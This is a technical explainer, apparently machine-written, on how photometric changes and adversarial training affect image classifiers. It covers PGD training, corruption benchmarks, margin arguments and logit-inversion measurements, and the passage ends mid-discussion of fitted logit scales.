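# How brightness, contrast, sharpness and blur affect image classifiers, and how adversarial training changes this

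## The transformations, the two kinds of training and what is measured

An image classifier is a program, now almost always a neural network, that takes in a picture and returns one label from a fixed list, such as "frog" or "truck". The picture is a grid of pixels, each with three numbers for its red, green and blue content. Researchers usually rescale these numbers so that 0 means none of that colour and 1 means full intensity. Changes that alter pixel values without moving anything in the picture are called photometric transformations, and the familiar ones are changes to brightness, contrast, sharpness and blur. For example, brightening a photograph of a frog changes nearly all of the numbers but doesn't move the frog. Moderate changes of this kind hardly affect a person's ability to recognise what is in the picture, but a classifier may switch its answer or become much less sure of it.

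Adversarial training teaches a classifier to withstand image changes computed to fool it. Someone who knows the network can compute an adjustment to each pixel, too small for a person to notice, that makes the network label a frog as a truck. The training isn't aimed at brighter or blurrier pictures, but it also changes how networks respond to them, for better in some cases and for worse in others. Published tests are hard to compare because the same word often refers to different operations.

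### Brightness, contrast, sharpness and blur

Write x for an image with values between 0 and 1, and clip(·) for the operation that replaces anything below 0 by 0 and anything above 1 by 1. Brightness has two common formulas:

additive: x′ = clip(x + b)

multiplicative: x′ = clip(a · x)

A contrast change moves values towards or away from the image's mean, m:

x′ = clip(m + c · (x − m))

Setting c = 1 leaves the picture unchanged, c = 0 turns it a uniform grey, and values above 1 push light and dark further apart. A picture with half its pixels at 0.2 and half at 0.6 shows how the formulas differ. Its mean is 0.4, and its two values are 0.4 apart.

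| Operation | New values | New mean | New gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add 0.2 | 0.4 and 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Multiply by 1.5 | 0.3 and 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Multiply by 0.5 | 0.1 and 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Contrast about the mean, c = 0.5 | 0.3 and 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.2 |

Adding a constant to every pixel changes the mean pixel value but not the differences between pixels. The contrast formula changes those differences while keeping the mean fixed. Multiplying every pixel by a fixed factor changes both, which is presumably why it has two names. *Understanding Invariance via Feedforward Inversion of Discriminatively Trained Classifiers* (Teterwak, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) calls this multiplication a brightness change. *Towards Compositional Adversarial Robustness* (Hsiung, Tsai and colleagues, 2022) calls it a contrast change and uses "brightness" for addition.

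Software libraries are no more consistent. Kornia's *Adjustment*, a documentation page for an image-processing library, lists two functions for brightness and two for contrast, and both pairs include multiplication by a factor. PyTorch's *Source code for torchvision.transforms.v2.functional._color* adjusts brightness by multiplication and contrast by blending the image with the mean of its greyscale version. One study's finding about "contrast" may therefore concern the same transformation as another study's finding about "brightness".

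Clipping matters too. Adding 0.5 turns every value above 0.5 into the same full intensity, and no later darkening brings the lost detail back.

Sharpness works by blending the image with a smoothed copy of itself, S(x):

x′ = clip(s · x + (1 − s) · S(x))

The sharpness factor is s. The formula returns the smoothed copy at s = 0 and the original at s = 1. At s = 2 it equals x + (x − S(x)), which adds a second copy of the detail that smoothing would have removed. Teterwak and colleagues use a scale with the same reference points. Both libraries compute the smoothed copy with a 3×3 window that gives the central pixel a weight of 5/13 and each of its eight neighbours a weight of 1/13. A pixel of 0.6 surrounded by pixels of 0.4 drops to about 0.48 at s = 0 and rises to about 0.72 at s = 2. The window is three pixels wide at every resolution, so the same setting affects a 32-pixel thumbnail more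 than a 224-pixel photograph.

Blur replaces each pixel by a weighted average of its surroundings. Gaussian blur gives a neighbour at distance d a weight proportional to exp(−d²/2σ²), where σ, in pixels, sets the width. Defocus blur imitates an out-of-focus lens and weights all pixels within a disk of radius r equally. Both remove high spatial frequencies (the rapid variation in brightness that makes up fine detail) and largely preserve low ones (the broad shading). Lowering the contrast shrinks coarse and fine variation by the same factor.

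### Logits and softmax

The last layer of a classifier produces one raw score for every class. These scores are the logits, and they can be any numbers at all. The softmax function turns them into probabilities by raising e to the power of each logit and dividing by the total:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

Suppose there are three classes, frog, truck and ship, and a picture yields the logits (4, 1, 0). The exponentials are about 54.6, 2.7 and 1, which sum to 58.3, so "frog" gets a probability of about 94%. Adding 3 to every logit gives (7, 4, 3). This multiplies each exponential and their sum by e³, so the factor cancels and the probabilities stay the same. Halving the original logits to (2, 0.5, 0) keeps "frog" as the top class but lowers its probability to about 74%.

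Teterwak and colleagues call these two manipulations logit shifting and logit scaling. Adding the same constant to every logit doesn't change the softmax output. Multiplying the logits by a positive factor changes the confidence but not the predicted class. So making a picture brighter or blurrier can change the logits a good deal without making any correct prediction wrong.

### Standard and adversarial training

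Training needs a measure of error for each picture, the loss. The usual choice is the cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability that the network assigns to the correct class. If the example picture really shows a frog, the loss is about 0.07 at 94% and 0.31 at 74%. Standard training adjusts the network's weights, θ, to make the average loss small on unaltered images, or on images with only ordinary flips and crops:

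min over θ of E[ ℓ(x, y; θ) ]

Here y is the correct label and E the average over the training data. Adversarial training puts a second optimisation inside the first:

min over θ of E[ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of ℓ(x + δ, y; θ) ]

The inner part searches for the change δ, no larger than the training radius ε, that raises the loss most while keeping x + δ between 0 and 1. The outer part then adjusts the weights to lower the loss on that altered image. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017), by Aleksander Madry and colleagues, treats attack and defence as this single min-max problem, which it calls a saddle point problem.

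The size of a change depends on the norm used to measure it. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single pixel value. The ℓ2 norm is the square root of the sum of the squared changes, so a limit on it allows a large change to a few pixels or a small change to all of them.

Nobody can solve the inner maximisation exactly for a large network, so practitioners approximate it, most often by projected gradient descent. For the ℓ∞ norm, one step is:

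δ ← Π( δ + α · sign(∇ℓ(x + δ, y; θ)) )

The gradient ∇ℓ, taken with respect to δ, gives the direction in which changing each pixel value raises the loss. Each step moves every value by α in that direction, and the projection Π then brings the perturbation back into the permitted region if it has left. With ε = 8/255 and α = 2/255, five steps in the same direction would change a pixel value by 10/255, and Π reduces that change to 8/255. For the ℓ2 norm, the step divides the gradient by its length instead of taking the sign of each entry. *On the Effectiveness of Adversarial Training Against Common Corruptions* (Kireev, Andriushchenko and Flammarion, 2021) uses a single step of size ε when the radius is small and ten smaller steps at 8/255 and above, because at those radii a network can learn to resist the one-step attack but remain vulnerable to the ten-step attack.

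The radii are now conventional. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020), a public leaderboard of hardened classifiers, uses 8/255 in ℓ∞ and 0.5 in ℓ2 for CIFAR-10, which has 32×32 colour pictures in ten classes. For ImageNet, whose standard version has a thousand classes and far larger pictures, it uses 4/255 in ℓ∞. On the usual scale of 256 intensity levels, 8/255 is eight levels. An ℓ2 budget of 0.5, spread evenly over the 3,072 numbers of a CIFAR-10 picture, is a little over two levels each. Photometric changes are mostly much bigger. For example, adding 0.1 to a picture, a modest brightening, shifts it by more than 25 levels.

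Some authors use the term "adversarial training" more loosely. *A Mechanistic Analysis of Adversarial Fine-tuning of Vision Transformers* (2026) uses it to mean further training on pictures with Gaussian blur or Gaussian noise. This procedure doesn't search for the worst change, so its results are only weak evidence about training that does.

### CIFAR-10-C and ImageNet-C

Most of the accuracy figures in this field come from two test sets that Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, built by distorting the test pictures of CIFAR-10 and the validation pictures of ImageNet. There are 15 distortions, or corruptions, in four groups:

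- noise: Gaussian, shot and impulse noise
- blur: defocus, frosted glass, motion and zoom blur
- weather: snow, frost, fog and brightness
- digital: contrast, elastic stretching, pixelation and JPEG compression

Each of the 15 corruptions comes at five severities, which makes 75 test conditions. For each corruption, the data files described in *CIFAR-10-C and CIFAR-10-P* (2019) contain the 10,000 test pictures first at severity 1 and last at severity 5. Hendrycks and Dietterich ask that nobody train networks on these corruptions, because that would make the networks look more robust than they are.

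The exact settings are in the code. YAMLE, a machine-learning library, includes an adaptation of the benchmark's own program, with these values from severity 1 to severity 5:

| Corruption | Pictures up to 32 pixels (CIFAR-10-C) | Pictures of 65 pixels or more (ImageNet-C) |
|---|---|---|
| Brightness, amount added | 0.05, 0.1, 0.15, 0.2, 0.3 | 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4, 0.5 |
| Contrast, factor c | 0.75, 0.5, 0.4, 0.3, 0.15 | 0.4, 0.3, 0.2, 0.1, 0.05 |
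| Defocus blur, disk radius in pixels | 0.3, 0.4, 0.5, 1, 1.5 | 3, 4, 6, 8, 10 |
| Gaussian blur, σ in pixels | 0.4, 0.6, 0.7, 0.8, 1 | 1, 2, 3, 4, 6 |

The benchmark changes contrast with the formula given earlier, using a separate mean for each colour channel. To change brightness, it converts the picture to hue, saturation and value, adds the same amount to every pixel's value, and converts back. A pixel's value is the largest of its three colour numbers. This is plain addition for a grey pixel, but for a coloured pixel it multiplies all three numbers by a factor that varies from pixel to pixel. For example, adding 0.2 to the value of a reddish pixel of (0.6, 0.3, 0.3) gives (0.8, 0.4, 0.4), whereas plain addition would give (0.8, 0.5, 0.5).

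All the brightness amounts in the table are positive and all the contrast factors are below 1, so the benchmarks never darken an image or increase its contrast. They don't sharpen images either. A network could get a perfect benchmark score and still fail badly at any of these. The same severity level can also mean different amounts of change in the two sets. A contrast factor of 0.4 is severity 1 in ImageNet-C but severity 3 in CIFAR-10-C. On 32-pixel images, the defocus disk at the three lowest severities has a radius of 0.5 or less and covers just one pixel, so the only blur is a faint Gaussian one from the smoothing that the program applies to the disk's edge.

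Hendrycks and Dietterich supply four extra corruptions for developers to tune on, separate from the standard 15: Gaussian blur, speckle noise, spatter and saturation. *Mimicking Human Visual Development for Learning Robust Image Representations* (2025) trains networks on Gaussian-blurred pictures and tests them on the standard 15, on the grounds that the two do not overlap. However, Gaussian blur closely resembles the defocus blur in the standard set, as the defocus settings show.

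### Three measures that can disagree

The most sensitive measure is the change in the logits, the network's raw scores, between the original picture and the transformed one. One can then test how much of that change a simple rule explains. Teterwak and colleagues look for the single number that best restores the original logits when added to all the logits of the transformed picture, and separately for the single multiplier that best restores them. In the halved example (2, 0.5, 0), multiplying by 2 restores the original logits exactly. Measuring logits detects changes that don't alter the predicted label, but it can also make a harmful change look small. If the logits go from (1.1, 1, 0) to (1, 1.1, 0), they have barely changed, but the answer is now wrong.

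Corruption benchmarks report average accuracy at a fixed setting. They set the contrast of every picture to, say, 0.3 and count the correct labels. The results are harder to compare when networks differ in clean accuracy, the accuracy on unaltered pictures. Imagine a network with 95% clean accuracy and 75% at low contrast, and another with 85% and 73%. The first is more accurate on low-contrast pictures, but it lost 20 points to the transformation, while the second lost 12. Which is more stable depends on whether one compares their accuracy at low contrast or their drop in accuracy. This matters for adversarial training, which tends to reduce clean accuracy as the radius grows. Hendrycks and Dietterich provide a score for each comparison. Their corruption error adds up a network's error rates over the five severities and divides by the same sum for AlexNet, an older network used as a baseline.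 The relative version first subtracts each network's clean error from its error rates.

Accuracy at the worst setting is a stricter measure. For each picture, the evaluator searches an allowed interval for the brightness or contrast that does the most harm, and the picture counts as correct only if the network still classifies it correctly at that setting. This search is called a semantic attack. Hsiung and colleagues run it much like projected gradient descent, except that it adjusts one number, the setting, while the pixel attack adjusts thousands. Accuracy at the worst setting can be far lower than accuracy at any fixed setting. For example, if there are ten pictures and five brightness settings, and the network misclassifies a different pair of pictures at each setting, accuracy is 80% at every fixed setting but 0% when each picture is tested at its own worst setting. The search may also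 miss the worst setting, in which case the reported accuracy is too high.

Adversarial training may make a network stable under changes in brightness, contrast, sharpness and blur as a by-product, or this stability may be a separate property that a network has to get some other way. If it is a by-product, then among networks that differ only in their training radius, those that better resist pixel attacks should lose less accuracy under each of the four transformations, even at the worst setting found by a search. It would look more like a separate property if adversarial training made the same network more stable under blur but less stable under contrast, or if training directly on brightness and contrast changes gave a stability that pixel-level training did not. Changes in the logits alone cannot settle the question, because a network can shift all its scores and still get every label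 right.

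## Theory: what robustness to tiny pixel changes does and does not guarantee

Adversarial training is meant to make a network classify every picture within a distance ε of each training picture correctly. If brightening or blurring a picture changed it by less than ε, this robustness would cover that change too. Beyond ε, the training objective guarantees nothing, and any stability depends on what else the network learned, so the size of each change must first be compared with ε.

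### How far a photometric change moves a picture

Brightening a CIFAR-10 image by adding 0.1 to each of its 3,072 values changes it by 0.1 × √3072, or about 5.5, in ℓ2 distance, ignoring clipping. This is about eleven times the usual ℓ2 training radius of 0.5. In ℓ∞ distance, the change is 25.5/255, about three times the usual radius of 8/255.

A contrast change moves each value by (1 − c) times its distance from the image's mean, so its ℓ2 size is

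‖x′ − x‖₂ = |1 − c| · s · √3072

where s is the spread (standard deviation) of the pixel values. With a spread of 0.25, reducing contrast to 30% gives 0.7 × 0.25 × 55.4, or about 9.7. That is 19 times the ℓ2 radius.

Kireev and colleagues measured the average ℓ2 change for each corruption in CIFAR-10-C:

| Severity | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness | 2.26 | 4.59 | 6.85 | 9.01 | 12.95 |
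| Contrast | 2.80 | 5.60 | 6.71 | 7.83 | 9.51 |
| Defocus blur | 0.43 | 1.06 | 1.61 | 2.09 | 2.98 |

The contrast row fits the formula at all five severities if s is about 0.20. Plain addition would give brightness figures of 2.8 at severity 1 and 16.6 at severity 5. The actual figures are lower because the benchmark adds less than the full amount to some colour values and because of clipping. The mildest defocus blur is the only one of the 75 test conditions with an average below 0.5.

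The distance a change moves a picture is a poor guide to how much it lowers accuracy. Kireev and colleagues point out that fog and brightness move pictures about equally far, yet fog lowers accuracy much more. So we can't conclude that adversarial training helps with blur simply because blur is a smaller change.

Adversarial training does not guarantee robustness even to changes inside the radius. Ding, Lui and colleagues (2019), in *On the Sensitivity of Adversarial Robustness to Input Data Distributions*, trained a CIFAR-10 network adversarially at a radius of 8/255. It withstood attacks of that size on 90.3% of the training pictures but only 43.2% of the test pictures. Nearly all the brightness and contrast changes in the benchmark fall outside the radius, so they lack even this partial protection, and any benefit comes from the network generalising to changes it was not trained on.

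Such generalisation does occur. Kireev and colleagues got their best average results on CIFAR-10-C by training with an ℓ2 radius of only 0.1, although the corruptions are typically tens of times larger. But resistance to worst-case attacks doesn't extend much beyond the training radius.

A linear score, w·x + b, shows how both can be true. A change δ shifts the score by w·δ. If an attacker chooses the direction, a change of length ε shifts the score by ε‖w‖. If the direction is random, a change of length L typically shifts it by only L‖w‖/√3072, because the effects of the individual pixel changes mostly cancel out. A random change of length 5.5 therefore typically shifts the score about as much as an attacker's change of length 0.1. Kireev and colleagues suggest that a similar mechanism, already known for Gaussian noise, may explain their results.

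However, photometric changes do not have random directions. Adding a constant to every pixel shifts the score by that constant times the sum of the weights. The shift is zero if the positive and negative weights balance, but it can be large if they don't. Lowering the contrast subtracts a fraction of the picture's own pattern of light and dark. The classifier relies on that pattern, so the effects on the score don't cancel out.

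### How low contrast shrinks a margin

Suppose a linear classifier answers "frog" when the following score is positive and "truck" when it is negative:

w·(x − m) + b

Here m is the image's mean. The first term is the evidence from the pattern of light and dark, and b is the score that a uniform grey picture with the same mean would get. If a frog picture has w·(x − m) = 2 and b = −0.5, its score is 1.5 at full contrast and 2c − 0.5 at contrast c, because reducing the contrast shrinks only the first term.

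| Contrast c | Score with b = −0.5 | Score with b = 0 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 | 2 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 0.25 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 0.2 | −0.1 | 0.4 |

With b = −0.5, the answer flips to "truck" once the contrast falls below 0.25, but with b = 0 it never flips, however faint the picture gets. The answer for a truck picture wouldn't flip with either value of b. Lowering the contrast can flip the answer only when the picture's evidence has to outweigh a constant that favors the other class.

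The right-hand column also shows that a classifier can be perfectly stable under contrast changes and still be easier to attack on low-contrast pictures. If w has length 1, the score is the ℓ2 distance to the decision boundary, also called the margin. With b = 0, reducing the contrast to 0.2 cuts the margin from 2 to 0.4. The classifier still gives the right answer, but an attack with an ℓ2 budget of 0.5 can now change it, which was impossible at full contrast.

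A close counterpart exists in real networks. In *Scalar Invariant Networks with Zero Bias*, Geng, Ye and colleagues (2022) removed the bias terms, the constants that a network's layers normally add. Without them, multiplying the input by a positive number multiplies every layer's output by the same number, so the logits all scale together and the top class stays the same. The researchers also had to drop or replace batch normalisation, a common layer type that breaks this proportionality.

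Geng and colleagues tested a 50-layer network on ImageNet with and without bias terms, using no adversarial training. Multiplying the pixel values by 0.1 reduced the accuracy of the version with bias terms from 75.4% to 47.3%, and multiplying by 0.05 reduced it to 21.8%. The version without bias terms scored 73.8% at every setting. They call this multiplication a contrast change, but it scales values towards black, not towards the image's mean. In the linear example, b includes the mean brightness's contribution to the score, so removing bias terms doesn't by itself make b zero.

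Per-image standardisation, which subtracts the picture's mean and divides by its spread, removes the effect of changing contrast about the mean. Lowering the contrast by a factor c multiplies both the spread and each pixel's difference from the mean by c, so c cancels and the network receives the same input. But the division also magnifies anything an attacker has added to the faded picture. At a contrast of 0.2, a perturbation of 8/255 has the same effect as one of 40/255 at full contrast.

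### When two classes fade towards the same grey

The linear example concerns one classifier, but a geometric argument covers all of them. Take two pictures of different classes, x₁ and x₂, and fade both towards the same grey, g:

xᵢ′ = g + c · (xᵢ − g)

If two pictures with different labels start a distance D apart, fading both to contrast c leaves them c · D apart. An attacker can turn each faded picture into anything within a ball of radius ε around it. The two balls touch when c · D = 2ε and overlap at any lower contrast. A picture in the overlap could have come from either original, so any label a classifier gives it will be wrong for at least one of them, and no classifier can be robust at both.

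Bhagoji, Cullina and Mittal (2019), in *Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness from Optimal Transport*, turned this idea into a general lower bound on error. They pair as many conflicting pictures as possible, one from each of two classes. Any classifier must make at least one error on each pair, and they prove that the best bound of this kind is exact if the classifier is unrestricted. *Characterizing the Optimal 0-1 Loss for Multi-class Classification with a Test-time Attacker* (2023) extends the method to more classes, where overlaps among three or more pictures also matter.

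*A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues, 2020) measured the ℓ∞ distance from each CIFAR-10 training picture to the nearest training picture of another class. The smallest distance was 0.212 and the average was 0.479. At a radius of 8/255, two balls overlap when their centres are less than 16/255, or about 0.063, apart. If all pictures faded towards the same grey, the balls around the closest pair would begin to overlap at a contrast of about 0.30, and those around a pair at the average distance at about 0.13.

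By this argument, conflicts on CIFAR-10-C would be absent at severities 1 to 3 and start at around severity 4, where the contrast factor is 0.3. Even at severity 5, where the factor is 0.15, a pair at the average distance would still be just far enough apart to avoid a conflict.

It has two further limits. First, real contrast changes preserve each image's mean, so two pictures generally fade towards different greys. If their means are 0.40 and 0.50, their ℓ∞ distance is always at least 0.10, and balls of radius 8/255 around them never overlap. In principle a classifier could still tell such pictures apart, but at very low contrast it would have to rely largely on average brightness, which is a poor guide to whether a picture shows a frog or a truck.

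Second, adversarial training trains a classifier to be robust only around full-contrast pictures, where the classes are far enough apart for robustness and accuracy to be compatible. Yang and colleagues prove that a robust and accurate classifier exists whenever different classes are at least 2r apart. Their classifier assigns each picture to the nearest class. A genuine example is at distance 0 from its own class and at least 2r from the others. An attack of size r can change each distance by at most r, so the correct class stays at least as close as any other.

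Training may fail to find a robust classifier even when one exists. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) constructs a family of problems in which a perfectly robust classifier always exists and an accurate one is easy to learn, but a robust one is hard to learn from data. Yang and colleagues saw a similar gap in practice. A CIFAR-10 network that they also trained on the test images reached 99.99% accuracy under attack, while networks trained with the same method but without the test images reached about 40%.

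The overlap argument therefore limits how robust a classifier can be to attacks on faded pictures. It doesn't show that adversarial training lowers accuracy on unattacked faded pictures, since the classifier only has to be right about each picture itself, not every picture in the ball around it. Showing that would require an assumption about what networks learn.

A network trained to disregard changes of up to eight intensity levels per pixel may plausibly also disregard patterns that faint when the picture contains nothing else. At severity 5, the contrast factor is 0.15, so in a picture whose pixel values have a spread of 0.20, a typical pixel differs from the mean by 0.03, or about eight levels. An attacker with a budget of 8/255 could therefore erase much of the picture. Whether the network treats the faint pattern as noise has to be tested, because it depends on how the training generalises.

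### Retraining on altered datasets

If small margins make robustness hard to achieve, then changing a dataset's contrast should change how robust a network can become on it, even when ordinary accuracy stays the same. Two groups tested this by training a new network on each altered version of a dataset and testing it on that same version. These experiments show how hard robustness is to learn at a given contrast, but not how a trained network reacts when the contrast of its input changes.

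Ding and colleagues altered CIFAR-10 with an operation they call saturation, which here has nothing to do with colour. It acts on each pixel value separately:

x′ = ½ + ½ · sign(2x − 1) · |2x − 1|^(2/p)

At level p = 2, pixel values stay the same. Higher levels push them away from 0.5 towards 0 or 1, and lower levels pull them towards 0.5. For example, a value of 0.6 becomes 0.72 at p = 4 and 0.52 at p = 1. At p = ∞, every value is 0 or 1. For each level, one network was trained in the standard way and another adversarially, using ten-step projected gradient descent with perturbations of up to 8/255. Adversarial accuracy is accuracy under an attack of the same kind and size.

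| Saturation level p | Standard training, clean accuracy | Adversarial training, clean accuracy | Adversarial training, adversarial accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 93.8% | 77.5% | 33.0% |
| 2 (original) | 95.0% | 85.4% | 43.2% |
| 4 | 93.8% | 80.4% | 64.0% |
| 8 | 93.3% | 80.4% | 78.1% |
| 16 | 92.9% | 79.9% | 79.4% |
| ∞ | 80.3% | 80.0% | 79.7% |

From p = 1 to p = 16, the clean accuracy of standard training varies by no more than about two points, while adversarial accuracy more than doubles. The p = 1 row is the closest to a loss of contrast. There, standard training loses 1.2 points of clean accuracy, while adversarial training loses 7.9 points of clean accuracy and 10.2 points of adversarial accuracy. This fits the margin argument well. The networks used per-image standardisation, which would cancel a plain contrast change but cannot undo saturation, because saturation stretches some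 parts of the intensity range more than others.

They did a similar test on MNIST, a set of small greyscale pictures of handwritten digits, by softening the edges of the strokes. They averaged each picture over a small window and then kept the larger of the original and averaged values at every pixel. Standard training scored between 98.5% and 99.3% on all versions. With adversarial training at a radius of 0.3, adversarial accuracy was 98.1% on pictures rounded to pure black and white, 95.1% on the originals and 83.1% on pictures softened with an eight-pixel window. They also changed the brightness of CIFAR-10 pictures by raising every pixel value to a power between 0.6 and 1.4. Accuracy hardly changed under standard training, but both clean and adversarial accuracy varied widely under adversarial training.

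Ding and colleagues then tested two possible explanations. One was that pixel values near 0 or 1 leave an attacker less room, because they can't go beyond those limits. When the researchers allowed attacks to exceed the limits, adversarial accuracy on fully saturated CIFAR-10 fell only from 79.7% to 79.4%, so lack of room was not the reason.

The other explanation was the distance between classes, which they measured as the ℓ2 distance from each picture to its nearest neighbours in other classes. This did rise and fall with adversarial accuracy across most of the datasets. To separate distance from other factors, they lowered the contrast of the original and the black-and-white digits, moving all pixel values towards 0.5, until their class distances matched those of the smoothed digits. At a matched distance of 6.85, resistance to attack was 89.6% for the smoothed digits, 94.9% for the originals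 at a contrast of 0.932 and 98.5% for the black-and-white digits at 0.790, essentially the same as at full contrast.

A margin argument can explain this only if it is based on single pixels rather than overall distance. After the contrast reduction, the black-and-white digits contain only the values 0.105 and 0.895. An attack of size 0.3 can raise the dark pixels no further than 0.405 and lower the light ones no further than 0.595, so rounding each pixel at 0.5 removes the attack completely. Smoothing creates intermediate greys, which the same attack can push across 0.5. Lower contrast makes robustness harder only when it brings pixel values that the classifier must tell apart so close together that the attack can make one pass for the other.

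Results on Fashion-MNIST, a dataset of clothing images, are similar. Replacing the photographs with black-and-white edge drawings lowered the clean accuracy of a classifier with standard training from 92.7% to 88.3%, but raised the adversarial accuracy of an adversarially trained classifier from 65.3% to 86.6%.

In *On Intrinsic Dataset Properties for Adversarial Machine Learning*, Pan and Zufelt (2020) changed contrast more directly. They trained new networks, without adversarial training, at half, normal and double contrast on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST, CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 (a hundred classes) and ImageNet. They attacked each network with four methods at sizes from 2/255 to 16/255, without a defence and after smoothing or compressing the attacked pictures.

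Clean accuracy changed little with contrast. At half, normal and double contrast, it was 98.0%, 98.3% and 98.4% on MNIST, and 69.5%, 70.1% and 68.0% on ImageNet. The differences were larger under attack. Among undefended MNIST networks, the half-contrast one was about 7 to 8 points less accurate than the others at 2/255, and the gap grew to 33 points under a one-step attack at 16/255. Higher contrast usually helped on CIFAR-10 as well, although double contrast sometimes did worse than normal at 16/255. Every undefended ImageNet network scored below 5% under attack, which is too low for a comparison.

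Pan and Zufelt suggest that higher contrast makes edges and other useful features easier to recognise. A simpler explanation is that the same attack is relatively stronger on a lower-contrast picture. Stretching an attacked half-contrast picture back to normal contrast doubles the perturbation, so an attack of 8/255 on half-contrast pictures is roughly equivalent to one of 16/255 on the originals. A network would therefore do worse at half contrast even if it had learnt exactly the same features. The study supports the link between contrast and margin, but because all its networks had standard training, it can't show whether adversarial training makes a network more sensitive to contrast.

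Robustness can also depend on the task a network learns, not only on pixel values. In *The Effects of Image Distribution and Task on Adversarial Robustness*, Kunhardt, Deza and Poggio (2021) blended MNIST and CIFAR-10 pictures half and half and trained standard networks to recognise either the digit or the object. Robustness to attack differed between the two tasks, even though both used the same kind of blended picture.

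## Measurements of logits as brightness and sharpness change

Theory does not determine how a trained network responds to changes larger than its training radius, so researchers have to measure it. When Teterwak and colleagues altered a robust network's logits and turned them back into pictures, the contrast and sharpness of the pictures changed, while the objects stayed much the same. This led them to measure how brightness and sharpness affect the logits of a robust network and a standard one.

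### Turning logits back into pictures

An ImageNet classifier reduces a picture to about a thousand logits. To find out how much information about the picture the logits retain, Teterwak and colleagues kept the classifier's weights fixed and trained a second network, the generator, to produce a picture from the logits. The generator also receives 120 random numbers, which supply details that the logits don't determine. A third network, the discriminator, scores pictures on how natural they look and how well they match the logits. The generator is trained to produce pictures that the discriminator scores as real.

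The main comparison is between two versions of ResNet-152, a 152-layer image classifier. One had standard training, and the other is the robust model from *Adversarial Robustness through Local Linearization* (Qin, Martens and colleagues, 2019). Each had its own generator, and all pictures were 64×64 pixels.

The robust network's logits gave better reconstructions. Four people compared pairs of reconstructions for 64 pictures and chose the robust network's version as closer to the original 76.5% of the time. An automatic measure of perceptual difference was also lower for the robust network (0.314) than for the standard one (0.376). So the robust network's logits keep more information about how a picture looks, including details unrelated to its class. But the robust network correctly labeled only 54% of its reconstructions, even among pictures whose originals it had classified correctly.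 The figure for the standard network was 49%.

They then altered the logits before reconstruction, holding the generator's random numbers constant:

| Change to the logits | Effect on the robust network's reconstructions | Effect on the standard network's reconstructions |
|---|---|---|
| Adding a constant (up to ±0.30 for the robust network, ±0.10 for the standard one) | Mainly contrast and sharpness, with subtle changes of shape | Some colour changes, and loss of content at large negative shifts |
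| Multiplying by a factor from 0.5 to 2 | Almost only contrast and sharpness | Slight changes of content, with little change in brightness except at the extremes |
| Adding separate random noise to each logit (variance 0.55) | Content changes, but pictures from the same logits still resemble each other | Much larger changes of content |

The subtle changes of shape could still matter. In a hockey scene, three players seemed to merge into one at larger shifts.

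Teterwak and colleagues conclude that the robust network represents an image's content by the direction of its logit vector. The logits (4, 1, 0) and (2, 0.5, 0) have the same direction but different lengths, so by this interpretation they would represent the same content at different contrast and sharpness. The standard network appears to use both direction and length to represent content.

This evidence has some weaknesses. The descriptions rest on looking at example pictures, and the ranges of the shifts differ between the networks. Adding 0.30 to each of a thousand logits moves the vector a distance of 9.5, whereas the random noise moves it about 23.5, so noise might change the content more partly because it is a bigger change. Finally, the generator learns which logits go with which kinds of photograph. It may have learned that blurry photographs tend to have short logit vectors, but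 that doesn't prove that blurring a photograph shortens its vector. Testing this requires altering the photographs themselves.

### Fitting a shift and a scale to each picture

In the supplement to their paper, Teterwak and colleagues multiplied the pixel values of a batch of pictures by a brightness factor and computed the new logits. For each picture, they then fitted a shift and, separately, a scale:

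original logits = altered logits + shift

original logits = altered logits × scale

They plotted the average shift and the average scale against the brightness factor, and did the same for sharpness factors between 0 and 2. At a factor of 1, the shift is 0 and the scale is 1. The curves run as follows:

| Fit | Robust network | Standard network |
|---|---|---|
| Shift against brightness | Rises as brightness increases | Rises to a peak, then falls |
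| Scale against brightness | Rises near the original brightness and peaks somewhat above it | Peaks at 1, at the original brightness |
| Shift against sharpness | Rises, with much larger values | Rises |
| Scale against sharpness | Rises, with much larger values | Rises |

In the robust network, brightness has a weaker relationship with the scale than with the shift.

The robust network's logits responded more to sharpness than the standard network's did, and more consistently to brightness. If adversarial training worked by making a network's scores insensitive to appearance, the robust network's curves should have been flatter than the standard network's.

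But a larger response doesn't necessarily mean more errors, because shifting or scaling all the logits equally doesn't change the predicted class. Only the part of the change that neither fit explains can change it, and Teterwak and colleagues don't report how large that part is.

The brightness curves also don't separate the effect of the mean from that of contrast. Multiplication changes both, so the robust network could be responding to either. No experiment changed contrast while keeping the mean fixed, so the only evidence on contrast comes from the reconstructions.

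It is strange that the shift depends on the picture at all. Because the softmax ignores shifts, training gives the network no reason to link them to brightness or sharpness, and Teterwak and colleagues attribute the link to an inductive bias, a tendency of the training procedure that its objective doesn't require. The gradients suggest where it might come from. The derivative of the cross-entropy with respect to logit i is

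∂ℓ/∂zᵢ = pᵢ − yᵢ

where yᵢ is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others. The probabilities sum to 1 and so do the yᵢ, which means that these derivatives sum to zero. The last layer has one weight vector for each class, and plain gradient descent therefore never moves the average of these vectors. The average keeps its random starting value, apart from any weight decay, a routine pull of all weights towards zero.

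The average logit equals this leftover average multiplied by the features that enter the last layer, up to a constant. If blurring a picture weakens its features, the average logit will also shift, in a direction that may depend on the random starting weights. The measurements cover only one robust and one standard network, so the direction of the shift curves could be due to chance.

### The direction of the scale curve

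The printed formula creates a puzzle about sharpness. Let z be the original logits and z′ the altered ones. If "best fit" has its usual meaning of least squares, the two fitted numbers are

shift = mean(z) − mean(z′)

scale = (z · z′) / (z′ · z′) = cos θ · ‖z‖ / ‖z′‖

where θ is the angle between the two logit vectors. Suppose sharpening a picture lengthens its logits from (4, 1, 0) to (5, 1.25, 0). The direction is the same, so cos θ is 1 and the scale is 0.8. Longer logits give a scale below 1, because the formula asks what would turn the altered logits back into the original ones.

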